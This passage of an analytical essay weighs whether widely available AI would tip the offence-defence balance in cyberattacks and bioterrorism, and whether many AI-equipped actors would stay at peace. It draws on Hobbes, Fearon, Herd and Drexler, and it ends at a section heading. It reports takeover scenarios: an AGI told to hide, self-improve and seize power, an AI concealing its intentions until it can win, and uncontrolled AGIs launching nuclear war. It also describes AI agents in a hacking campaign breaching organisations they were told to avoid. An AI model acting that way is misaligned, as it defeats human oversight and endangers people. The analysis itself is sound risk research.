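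The result depends heavily on the guess about how many people would try. If only one person in a billion tried each year, there would be one attempt a year, and a failure rate of 99% would be enough. Real attempts are also not independent. Police learn from failed plots what to look for, but a success can inspire imitators. Bostrom thinks people would be more likely to consider destroying a city once somebody had done it.

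The same calculation gives the simplest argument for restriction. If a million people had the capability instead of a billion, and they were no more malicious than anyone else, there would be one attempt every ten years. Keeping the yearly risk at 1% would then require about 90% of attempts to fail, rather than 99.99%. But restriction also takes AI away from nearly everyone who might have used it to prevent an attack, so each attempt might be more likely to succeed. In this example, restriction is still safer unless it makes success about a thousand times more likely per attempt.

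In 2015 Altman answered the question about Dr. Evil by saying that most humans are good. This is a strong answer when harms add up. Suppose the hundred people were burglars who each stole $10,000. The total loss would be $1 million, or a tenth of a cent for each of the billion people, which the honest majority could easily cover. Similarly, Bostrom observes that climate change would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars did so.

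If one successful attack is enough to do great harm, safety depends on how much good people can do to stop attacks rather than how many of them there are. The other 999,999,900 people in the example are as exposed to a new virus as they would be if half of them were criminals. They can help only by making attempts fail, for example by reporting a colleague's suspicious order or developing a vaccine.

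Separate harms can also add up to more than a society can absorb. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, each attacker might destroy only one city, but Bostrom thinks there would be hundreds of attackers. It is reassuring that good people outnumber bad ones only if each attack does little damage compared with what everyone else can repair.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Zuckerberg expects defenders to contain criminals because defenders will have more computing power. Whether that advantage can make anywhere near 99.99% of attacks fail depends on how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models this change.

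One of their two main examples is the search for zero days, software flaws that the makers and users of the software don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each side finds its flaws at random, and the defender's discoveries become useless to the attacker. On average, the number of flaws left for the attacker to use is:

A × (N − D) / N

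Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort. If each finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5, so the extra effort has helped the attacker. But if each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has no usable flaws.

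Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasions, with attackers gaining at first and defenders gaining later. An attacker can concentrate on any gap in a wall, so finishing the wall can be worth much more than starting it. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but didn't extend the line along the border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany took advantage of this gap in its successful attack.

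Defence is sure to gain in the end if four conditions are met: the defender can hold any point it covers fully, it can cover every point with enough investment, some points are exposed when it invests less, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it gets through somewhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If there are ten missiles, one hits the ship on average. If there are 1,000, 100 hit on average. The attacker keeps gaining even though both sides have increased their investment equally. The hundred attempters are like these missiles if each always has some small chance of success.

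Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism for later work. Pathogens seem to fit their conditions poorly if defenders deal with them one at a time. A vaccine can protect people against a known virus, but nearly everyone may be vulnerable to a new one. A program has a limited number of flaws, whereas nobody knows how many dangerous pathogens are possible, so defenders may never be able to counter them all. Protection that works against any airborne germ, such as filtered air and good masks, fits the conditions much better, because a country could in principle cover most of the places where people infect one another.

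There are too many crowds to guard them all, but the damage from an attack on one crowd doesn't spread to others. The total harm is therefore the sum of the harm from each attack, and a society with few attackers can survive it.

Software fits the model best, but the model favors defenders by assuming that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that a flaw stops being dangerous once a defender finds it. In practice, someone then has to write a repair, and every user has to install it.

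### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models skilled at hacking that selected partners received first. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it.

Strong evidence points to a jump in AI's ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

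It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

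The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this result for a defender who has already found nearly all the flaws. The surge at the 21 organisations suggests that most software is far from that point, and may still be at the stage where better tools help attackers more than defenders.

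Attackers don't have to wait long for similar tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

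Users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, found that these models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stayed that size, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of the closed models and $1.19 with one of the open ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded company.

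Defenders can use those few months to prepare, and many organisations need all of that time. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos, and Moody's warned that patching times may have changed since. Organisations also have more to patch, as Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security fixes in three consecutive monthly releases.

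A hacking campaign in 2026 showed the danger of slow patching. On 27 August the makers of PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing, issued emergency repairs for two flaws. Four days later one attacker started work on an AI-assisted attack and broke into the first victim's system in less than four hours. GreyNoise, a security company that tracked the campaign, identified 395 victims in 48 countries. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. GreyNoise's researchers told SC Media that the agents did most of the work by themselves (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026).

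More than half of the victims were in education. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into organisations in some of them anyway. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 victims, or about 3%. Organisations that had installed the patch promptly could no longer be broken into through these flaws.

The PaperCut campaign was a harm that adds up. It was expensive and unpleasant for hundreds of schools and companies, but they could recover, and everyone else could learn from it. A society of AI-equipped people could survive years of such attacks while defenders catch up. An attack that disabled a country's power grid for months would be much harder to recover from, because hospitals, water supplies and repair crews all depend on electricity. We can't tell from this evidence how likely such an attack is. But Epoch AI concluded that if abilities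 like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

### Novices in a laboratory

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But making a virus also requires the skill to do the laboratory work by hand.

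*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with this. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI.

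Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 people without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers on some tasks, and the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

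Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval includes both AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So AI probably helped somewhat, and a very large effect is unlikely, at least for novices using these models.

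In the example with 100 attempts, making each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 1.4%. A tenfold increase in the number of people who try would raise it more, so AI might add more risk by making more people think they could succeed than by making each of them slightly better at it. The trial was not designed to measure whether AI leads more people to try, since everyone in it had already agreed to take part.

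In the group without AI, about 93% of members failed to finish the core tasks, a high rate but far below the 99.99% in the example. An attacker would face many obstacles that the participants didn't, such as having to obtain a laboratory and work in secret, and the tasks were a long way from producing a weapon. Still, inexperience alone doesn't give the protection the example requires, so most of it has to come from other obstacles.

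Small improvements at each step can also produce a sudden improvement in the whole. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to nearly 8%, or 32 times as high. Before the improvements are that large, a trial might find that people get further without finishing more often, as Hong and colleagues did. We can't tell from their result whether the same experiment with later models would also find little difference.

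Evidence on newer models is thinner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes the findings as mixed. In one set of experiments, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but all the tasks were done on a computer. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, the people to worry about are more capable than the general public but far fewer.

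Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which the AI company asked novices to plan how they would recreate a dangerous virus. Reflection compared the help they got from its Beam model with the help they got from Kimi K3, an earlier model by another company. The trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work. Reflection wrote that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

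Reflection was trying to measure marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one model. But if each of ten successive models is 20% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the increase looks small at every release, even though the tenth model is about six times as helpful as the model that came before the first.

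### Whether a warning would come first

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk, and calls for extra humility. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, perhaps because hacking is more profitable. This is reassuring about ordinary criminals but offers little reassurance about the apocalyptic residual, who are not motivated by money.

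Zuckerberg expects controls on dangerous materials to be easier than controls on knowledge. Governments have kept most people from getting nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is rare. They could not have done so if a bomb could be made from glass and batteries, as in Bostrom's thought experiment. This suggests that material controls can keep p low in biology as long as an attacker needs at least one thing that few suppliers sell and no one can easily make at home.

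He wants faster cures, partly through quicker approval by regulators. These would limit the damage from an attack that had already succeeded, and would help against natural diseases too. But the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and by then the virus had spread to almost every country. AI could speed up the search for a vaccine far more easily than it could speed up the manufacture and delivery of billions of doses.

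Like Zuckerberg, Scott Alexander would wait for harmful cases to appear before changing course. He defends this policy in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but is much less optimistic than Zuckerberg about where it will lead. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to share its work, but is now neutral on open-weight models and expects governments to ban them after the first serious incident. He thinks people resist preparing for a disaster and then eagerly overreact to a small one, so campaigners should save their political influence for dangers that will give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

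Alexander thinks there will be a warning before bioterrorism becomes much deadlier, because most bioterrorists are very bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups and individuals, the median number of deaths is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from one victim to many others. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A campaign of poisoned letters might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and act.

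A median of zero deaths is weak evidence about the worst case, since a single attack with a contagious pathogen could outweigh all the failures on the list. The poor record also makes a warning less likely, because most attacks that kill nobody will not frighten a government into acting. Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that there may be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

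Suppose, for illustration, that AI goes from making attackers twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective. That takes about nine doublings. If each took 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking ability, the whole change would take three and a half years, though biology could be faster or slower. Suppose also that there is an attempt every two years on average, and that one attempt in five kills somebody. The chance of a deadly attack during those three and a half years would then be only about 30%, so there would probably be no such attack to serve as a warning.

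Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. Ten times as many attempts would raise the chance of a deadly attack in the same period to 97%, making a warning almost certain. His case for waiting therefore depends on AI encouraging many incompetent attackers before it helps a competent one. That is plausible, since both groups would get the tools at the same time and there are more incompetent people. But the first attacker to benefit could also be a trained biologist, in which case smaller disasters would not come first.

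Alexander thinks hacking will alarm people enough to act, even if there is no biological warning. But a government alarmed by attacks on schools' computers might restrict AI's hacking skills and not its knowledge of biology. A ban also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, as AISI points out. A warning would therefore come in time only if those models were not yet capable of the disaster it warned about.

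## Would many AI-equipped actors stay at peace?

Even if a society learned to survive the few people who would try to destroy civilisation, it could still end in war. People, companies and governments that only want to live and prosper may attack one another out of fear. Thomas Hobbes explained in *Leviathan* (1651) how this happens among people with no government above them.

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. People with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and can't share it become enemies. Someone who plants a field and builds a house can expect others to come and take them, and the new owner will face the same threat. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thinks the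 most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they become dangerous.

Even people content with what they have must do this. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and anyone who only defended themselves against them would not last long. Hobbes therefore uses "war" to mean much more than battles. War lasts as long as people have no assurance that others won't fight, much as bad weather means more than a shower or two.

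Altman and Musk expected a balance of power, in which AIs of similar strength would restrain one another. Hobbes argued instead that similar strength gives each person a hope of winning and a reason to strike first. The outcome depends largely on whether some common power can punish an attacker. The tenant and her landlord don't plan to kill each other over $2,000, partly because the police would arrest the killer. Kings have no police above them, and Hobbes pictured them as gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. He thought this standoff caused less misery than fighting among individuals, because kings protect their subjects' work.

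AI-equipped citizens would have little reason to fear one another while their state remained stronger than any of them. States don't have this protection from one another, and citizens would lose it if private AIs became too powerful for the police to restrain.

### Why rational rivals fight

Rivals who fear each other could still make a deal, so fear alone doesn't explain war. If two countries fight for a year and end up dividing a province in half, both would have been better off dividing it that way at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon considered three reasons why rational leaders might fail to find such a deal.

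One cause of war is private information, combined with a reason to lie about it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better information about both armies, but Russia's leaders would not have believed Japan if it had just announced that its army was good. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have made winning less likely.

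AI could make this problem worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of its abilities are imprecise. To prove that it could shut down a rival's power grid, a country could reveal the software flaw it meant to use, but the rival would then fix the flaw.

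Fearon also considers whether rivals go to war because they can't divide what is at stake, such as which prince gets a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing, because the loser can usually accept money or a concession on another issue. Similarly, even if sole control of the first superintelligence seemed indivisible, its owner could share the wealth it produced, though the owner could later stop sharing.

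That is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

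Fearon works out how large the advantage of striking first must be to rule out peace. Let the prize be worth 1. Side A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A expects p_f − c_A from attacking, so it won't accept a smaller share in peace. B expects 1 − p_s − c_B from attacking, so it will leave A at most p_s + c_B. No peaceful split satisfies both when:

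p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

For example, suppose whichever side strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Each expects 60% of the prize from a surprise attack, so no peaceful split can satisfy both. If each side lost a quarter of the prize instead, each would settle for 45%, and they could make a deal.

AI could affect both sides of the inequality. A cyberattack that disabled an enemy's communications in the first minute would increase the advantage of surprise. Armies of machines would reduce the sender's losses in a war, leaving fewer peaceful settlements that both actors would prefer to fighting.

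Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this extreme. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the benefits of attacking first, they didn't think war was inevitable no matter how they settled their disputes. After all, they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. A technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely can even discourage war, if leaders care most about survival.

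### When a rival is about to get stronger

A sudden change in relative power can cause war even if neither side gains from attacking by surprise. Suppose two equally strong countries, A and B, are dividing something worth 100 in the present and 1,000 in the future, and B will soon have a much better AI. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 10 and settle how both amounts are divided. A has a 0.5 chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 0.2 chance if it waits.

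If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,100 − 10, or 540. If A waits, B can offer it the entire present, worth 100. But in the future A could expect only 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or 190, from a war, so B would not need to offer it more than that. Peace would give A 290 in total.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 540 | 540 |
| Peace, if nothing binds B | 290 | 810 |
| Binding equal split | 550 | 550 |

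Both countries prefer the equal split to war, but B can't credibly promise to keep to it. To make peace as attractive as war, B would have to promise A at least 440 in the future, but once B was stronger it could hand over only 190. A can foresee this, so it attacks, and each country ends up with 10 less than a binding split would have given it.

Neither side has misunderstood the other, and A doesn't need to think that B will invade. As Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. He considers such preventive motives more important in history than the advantage of surprise. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

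Concessions now can make up for a small loss of power, but not for a large and sudden one. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, peace would be worth 100 + 440, the same as fighting now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Changes in relative power that once took a generation might then take two or three years, leaving little time to make up for them through gradual concessions.

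Rendall and colleagues also describe how AI could help keep the peace by helping countries monitor arms agreements and perhaps allowing them to make binding commitments. In the example, B could put its army under the control of an AI that would enforce the equal split whatever B's future leaders wanted. A would have to be certain that B couldn't secretly alter the AI or build another army, so it would have to trust an inspection of B's machines instead of B's promise.

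### Obedient AIs with many owners

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a world in which AIs do exactly what their owners tell them. Herd, who works on alignment, expects the first AGIs to have intent alignment, partly because the people in charge of building them like power, and partly because it seems easier to make an AI follow instructions than to give it good values.

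The first group to own an AGI could attempt what Herd calls a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building one. If AI improves fairly slowly, this AGI would have no miraculous weapon for doing so. It would have to sabotage other projects through their software and then watch the world for new ones. Its owners might not dare to try, since the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

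If they didn't, more and more people would own AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better ones. Herd thinks somebody would eventually tell their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build automated factories underground or far from Earth and use them to develop weapons until it found one that would work. The first owner to attempt this would probably win.

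Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once by many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. Most people probably don't have these preferences, since they would rather live in peace than rule the world, as long as nobody else was about to attack. Fearon expects a small number of states that prefer peace in this way to reach it easily by talking.

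This becomes much harder as the number of actors grows. Suppose each owner of an AGI is 99% likely to be peaceful. With nine owners, each can be about 92% sure that the other eight are all peaceful. With a hundred, each can be only 37% sure that all the others are, and with a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Even owners who didn't want to conquer anyone would then have Hobbes's reason for striking first. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

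Eli Tyre reaches a similar conclusion in a passage that Herd quotes. Tyre argues that the need for a pivotal act depends on whether powerful AIs would end up fighting with a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody could develop and use cheaply or quietly. Tyre considers this likely because attackers can choose their method, so defenders who are safe against ninety-nine kinds of attack could still lose to the hundredth.

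But an attacker with a choice of methods doesn't always have one that works. Russia could choose where and how to attack Ukraine in 2022, and it still failed to conquer the country. German submarines had a great advantage over merchant ships for part of the First World War, but Germany still lost the war. Tyre's argument holds only if one method of attack can decide the whole conflict before defenders can adapt.

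Steve Byrnes, in Herd's summary, is more concerned with AGIs that nobody controls. They might attack, for example by setting off a full nuclear exchange, before people had secured their computer networks and other defences. Herd finds this less likely because he expects AIs to follow instructions. Better alignment would address Byrnes's concern but could increase the danger that concerns Herd, because a would-be conqueror needs an AI that reliably obeys. Tyre's conditions concern the weapons themselves, so they matter whether a person or a runaway AI decides to attack.

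### Whether a late attack is easier than an early one

Two of Herd's claims seem to contradict each other. He thinks the owners of the first AGI would find it hard to stop everyone else from building one, but also that a later owner who attacked first would probably win. To win, that owner would have to stop everyone else, including people who hadn't yet built an AGI, and this should be harder with a hundred rivals than with none.

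Herd partly accepted this. Two days after publishing, he clarified that by "difficult" he meant risky or bloody, and added that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway. This removes most of the contradiction, because a government might refuse to start a war that could kill millions, but a more vicious owner would go ahead. Later AGIs might also have better weapons, though they would face better defences.

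In the revised argument, many equally powerful owners may never exist, because the first owners would prevent it. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more AGIs, enforce it with as little violence as possible, and share the benefits widely. This solution would alarm supporters of the extension-of-will view, since it gives a few people the unchallengeable power that OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid.

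### Nine nuclear states

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine now have them. Herd considers this fairly similar to his scenario, but points out that only nine countries have had to show restraint.

In the example of A and B, peace becomes possible without any trust once war is destructive enough. If each country lost 450 from war instead of 10, A could expect only 0.5 × 1,100 − 450, or 100, from fighting. It would do no worse by accepting the present 100 and letting B have the entire future. Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war in this way, as long as each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, but the resulting peace may be unfair.

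Fearon thinks AGI will leave this situation largely intact. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every missile. An attacker could never test such a complicated plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with a far larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

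This is a strong argument about the physical balance between large nuclear powers, but leaders act on what they believe. In another chapter of the same book, Karl Mueller warns that a country might attack because it feared that its rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, even if the rival could not do so. Leaders might also have little time to check whether such a fear was justified. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the administration would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within a day.

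Nuclear deterrence is weaker evidence about private owners of AGI. A country that launches missiles reveals where they came from, and the victim can destroy its cities in return. An AI in a hidden factory might attack without revealing its owner. Mueller sees this as a problem even between states, because a victim may not know whom to punish for a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination.

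Having more AGI owners would help in one way, because the others could join forces against an attacker, as a coalition did in 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. But that coalition had more than five months to prepare, and everyone knew who had invaded. An alliance of AGI owners would deter an attack only if its members expected to notice it and respond before it succeeded.

### Advisers who can see the loss coming

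Anyone with a superintelligent AI could ask it whether starting a war would be wise. If everybody stood to lose, all the AIs would presumably say so, and their owners could look for a better option.

Good advisers would prevent some wars. Fearon distinguishes disagreements that arise because war is complicated from those that arise because each side has secrets. An AI could reduce the first kind by helping leaders reason correctly from what they know, but it could not tell them what their rivals had hidden. Each leader's AI would also help the leader hide information and bluff, and bluffing makes honest warnings hard to believe. In July 1914 a German minister dismissed Russia's warnings in advance as "blustering", and an adviser without access to Russian secrets could not have been sure he was wrong.

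An adviser can't solve a commitment problem by understanding it. A's AI would calculate that peace was worth 290 to A and war 540, and if it served only A's interests, it would recommend war. B's AI would predict this but have no believable promise to suggest.

Rivals may compete even when they expect it to hurt them both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI under conditions it calls the "suicide region", where each country would rather be first than second, although both expect to lose overall because of the danger of misaligned AI. For example, if being first is worth −10, being second is worth −50, and neither racing is worth 0, a country that expects its rival to race will race too, to get −10 instead of −50. According to the model, voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work, because they leave these incentives unchanged.

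Root (2026) is more hopeful, finding in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Both findings can be right, because the incentive to race depends on whether the winner escapes any of the damage. If a misaligned AI would do 100 units of damage to each country regardless of who built it, neither would gain anything by being first. The more certain leaders were of that, the less reason they would have to race. AI advisers could therefore do a lot of good by showing that a disaster would affect everybody equally. Showing only that a disaster was possible would help much less, because leaders could still hope the race would end well and would want to be the winner if it did.

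### A thousandfold larger total

Conquest also becomes less attractive if everyone is about to be rich. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). When resources are fixed, one side can gain only what the other loses. If AI made total resources a thousand times larger, both sides could become far richer, and the difference between getting 50% and 90% of the total would seem small to them today. Drexler calls futures that leave almost everyone better off, and almost nobody worse off, "Paretotopian". The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that benefit some people without harming others.

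Suppose an actor, A, values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same to it. A has half of everything and could try to seize 90% of the future total. If the attempt fails, the conflict prevents any growth and A keeps only what it has today.

| Growth in total resources | Chance of success A needs for the attempt to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | Any chance |
| 50% | 41% |
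| Thousandfold | 92% |

With a thousandfold increase, sharing equally is worth log 1,000 to A, and seizing 90% is worth log 1,800. The first is 92% of the second, so A would be risking a vast improvement for a fairly small extra one.

The result depends on assuming that a failed attempt destroys the growth. If the loser instead ended up with 10% of the larger total, A would need a 73% chance of success whether or not the total had grown, because only proportions matter on a logarithmic scale. Drexler acknowledges that the scale is imperfect. In his example, most people would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than a windfall of $100 million, which suggests that once people are rich, they care even less about a larger share than the scale implies.

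However, abundance can make the problem of shifting power worse. If the future in the earlier example were worth 10,000 instead of 1,000, fighting now would give A 5,040 and waiting 2,090, so the advantage of fighting would rise from 250 to 2,950. But if A needed only 250 to satisfy all its wants, peace would have been enough even before the increase. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for people who want comfort, health and interesting things to do, since one person can have these without taking them from another. It is much weaker for anyone who wants as many resources as possible, and he writes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

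It also leaves out fear. A country might be content with a tenth of a huge total and still attack, because it expected a stronger rival to take that tenth away. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler agrees that abundance addresses motivation but not security. For security, he proposes rapidly building weapons and other systems that are useful only for defence, and letting rivals verify this without seeing each other's secrets. If his plan worked, A would no longer need to worry about B's larger share, because B couldn't use it to conquer anyone. The transition is the difficult part, since the first country with an impenetrable defence could attack others without fear of retaliation.

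Drexler expects uncertainty to encourage cooperation too, since nobody can be confident of winning an AI race. Rendall and colleagues worry that it will have the opposite effect, because each side may overestimate its chances. Even admitting uncertainty does not always make leaders cautious. In 1904 Japan's leaders chose war although their chief of staff gave them only an even chance of winning.

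### How much trust would be enough

Peace doesn't require A to be certain that B will keep its word. B would get 540 from a war, so it could offer A up to 560, as 100 now and a promise of 460 later. If B broke the promise, A would end up with 290. A should accept if it thinks B is at least 93% likely to keep its word.

Modern states usually lose far more by fighting each other than this example assumes. If each side lost 100 instead of 10, B could offer more and still be better off than at war, and A would have more reason to avoid fighting. A would then need to be only 56% confident. Partial reassurance can therefore prevent a war if both sides would lose enough by fighting it.

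*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about the United States. The paper examines how the country could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. If they were already very confident that the United States would gain and abuse such an advantage, convincing them otherwise would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure, in which case modest measures might reassure them enough to keep them from attacking.

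Rivals can reassure each other more easily if they can see what each other's AI is for, but the purpose of an AI system is harder to show than the purpose of a missile. In the book by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military uses of AI are closely intertwined and often work in the same way. To rule out a military use, an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Even a country with peaceful intentions might reasonably refuse, so its rivals couldn't infer much from a refusal. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware.

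Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the same book about whether a faster race to AGI would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when countries can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a quick, open race would shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. In the example, Kreps is worried about A misjudging its chances, but a faster race would also make those chances change more suddenly. Her proposal therefore helps with private information but could worsen the commitment problem, unless openness also helped rivals trust each other's promises.

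Countries can also make themselves harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. If a country could keep its AI running after a surprise attack, its rivals would gain less by attacking first. Suppose resilience reduced the chance of winning with a first strike from 70% to 55% in the gunslingers' calculation. Each side would still lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, so each would accept a 45% share, and a peaceful split would be possible again.

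Resilience helps much less with shifting power. Backup data centres for B's AI reduce A's chance of stopping B by force. But if A still thinks an attack could work, it has a reason to strike before B finishes building the backups.

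## Can personal agents bargain their way to cooperation?

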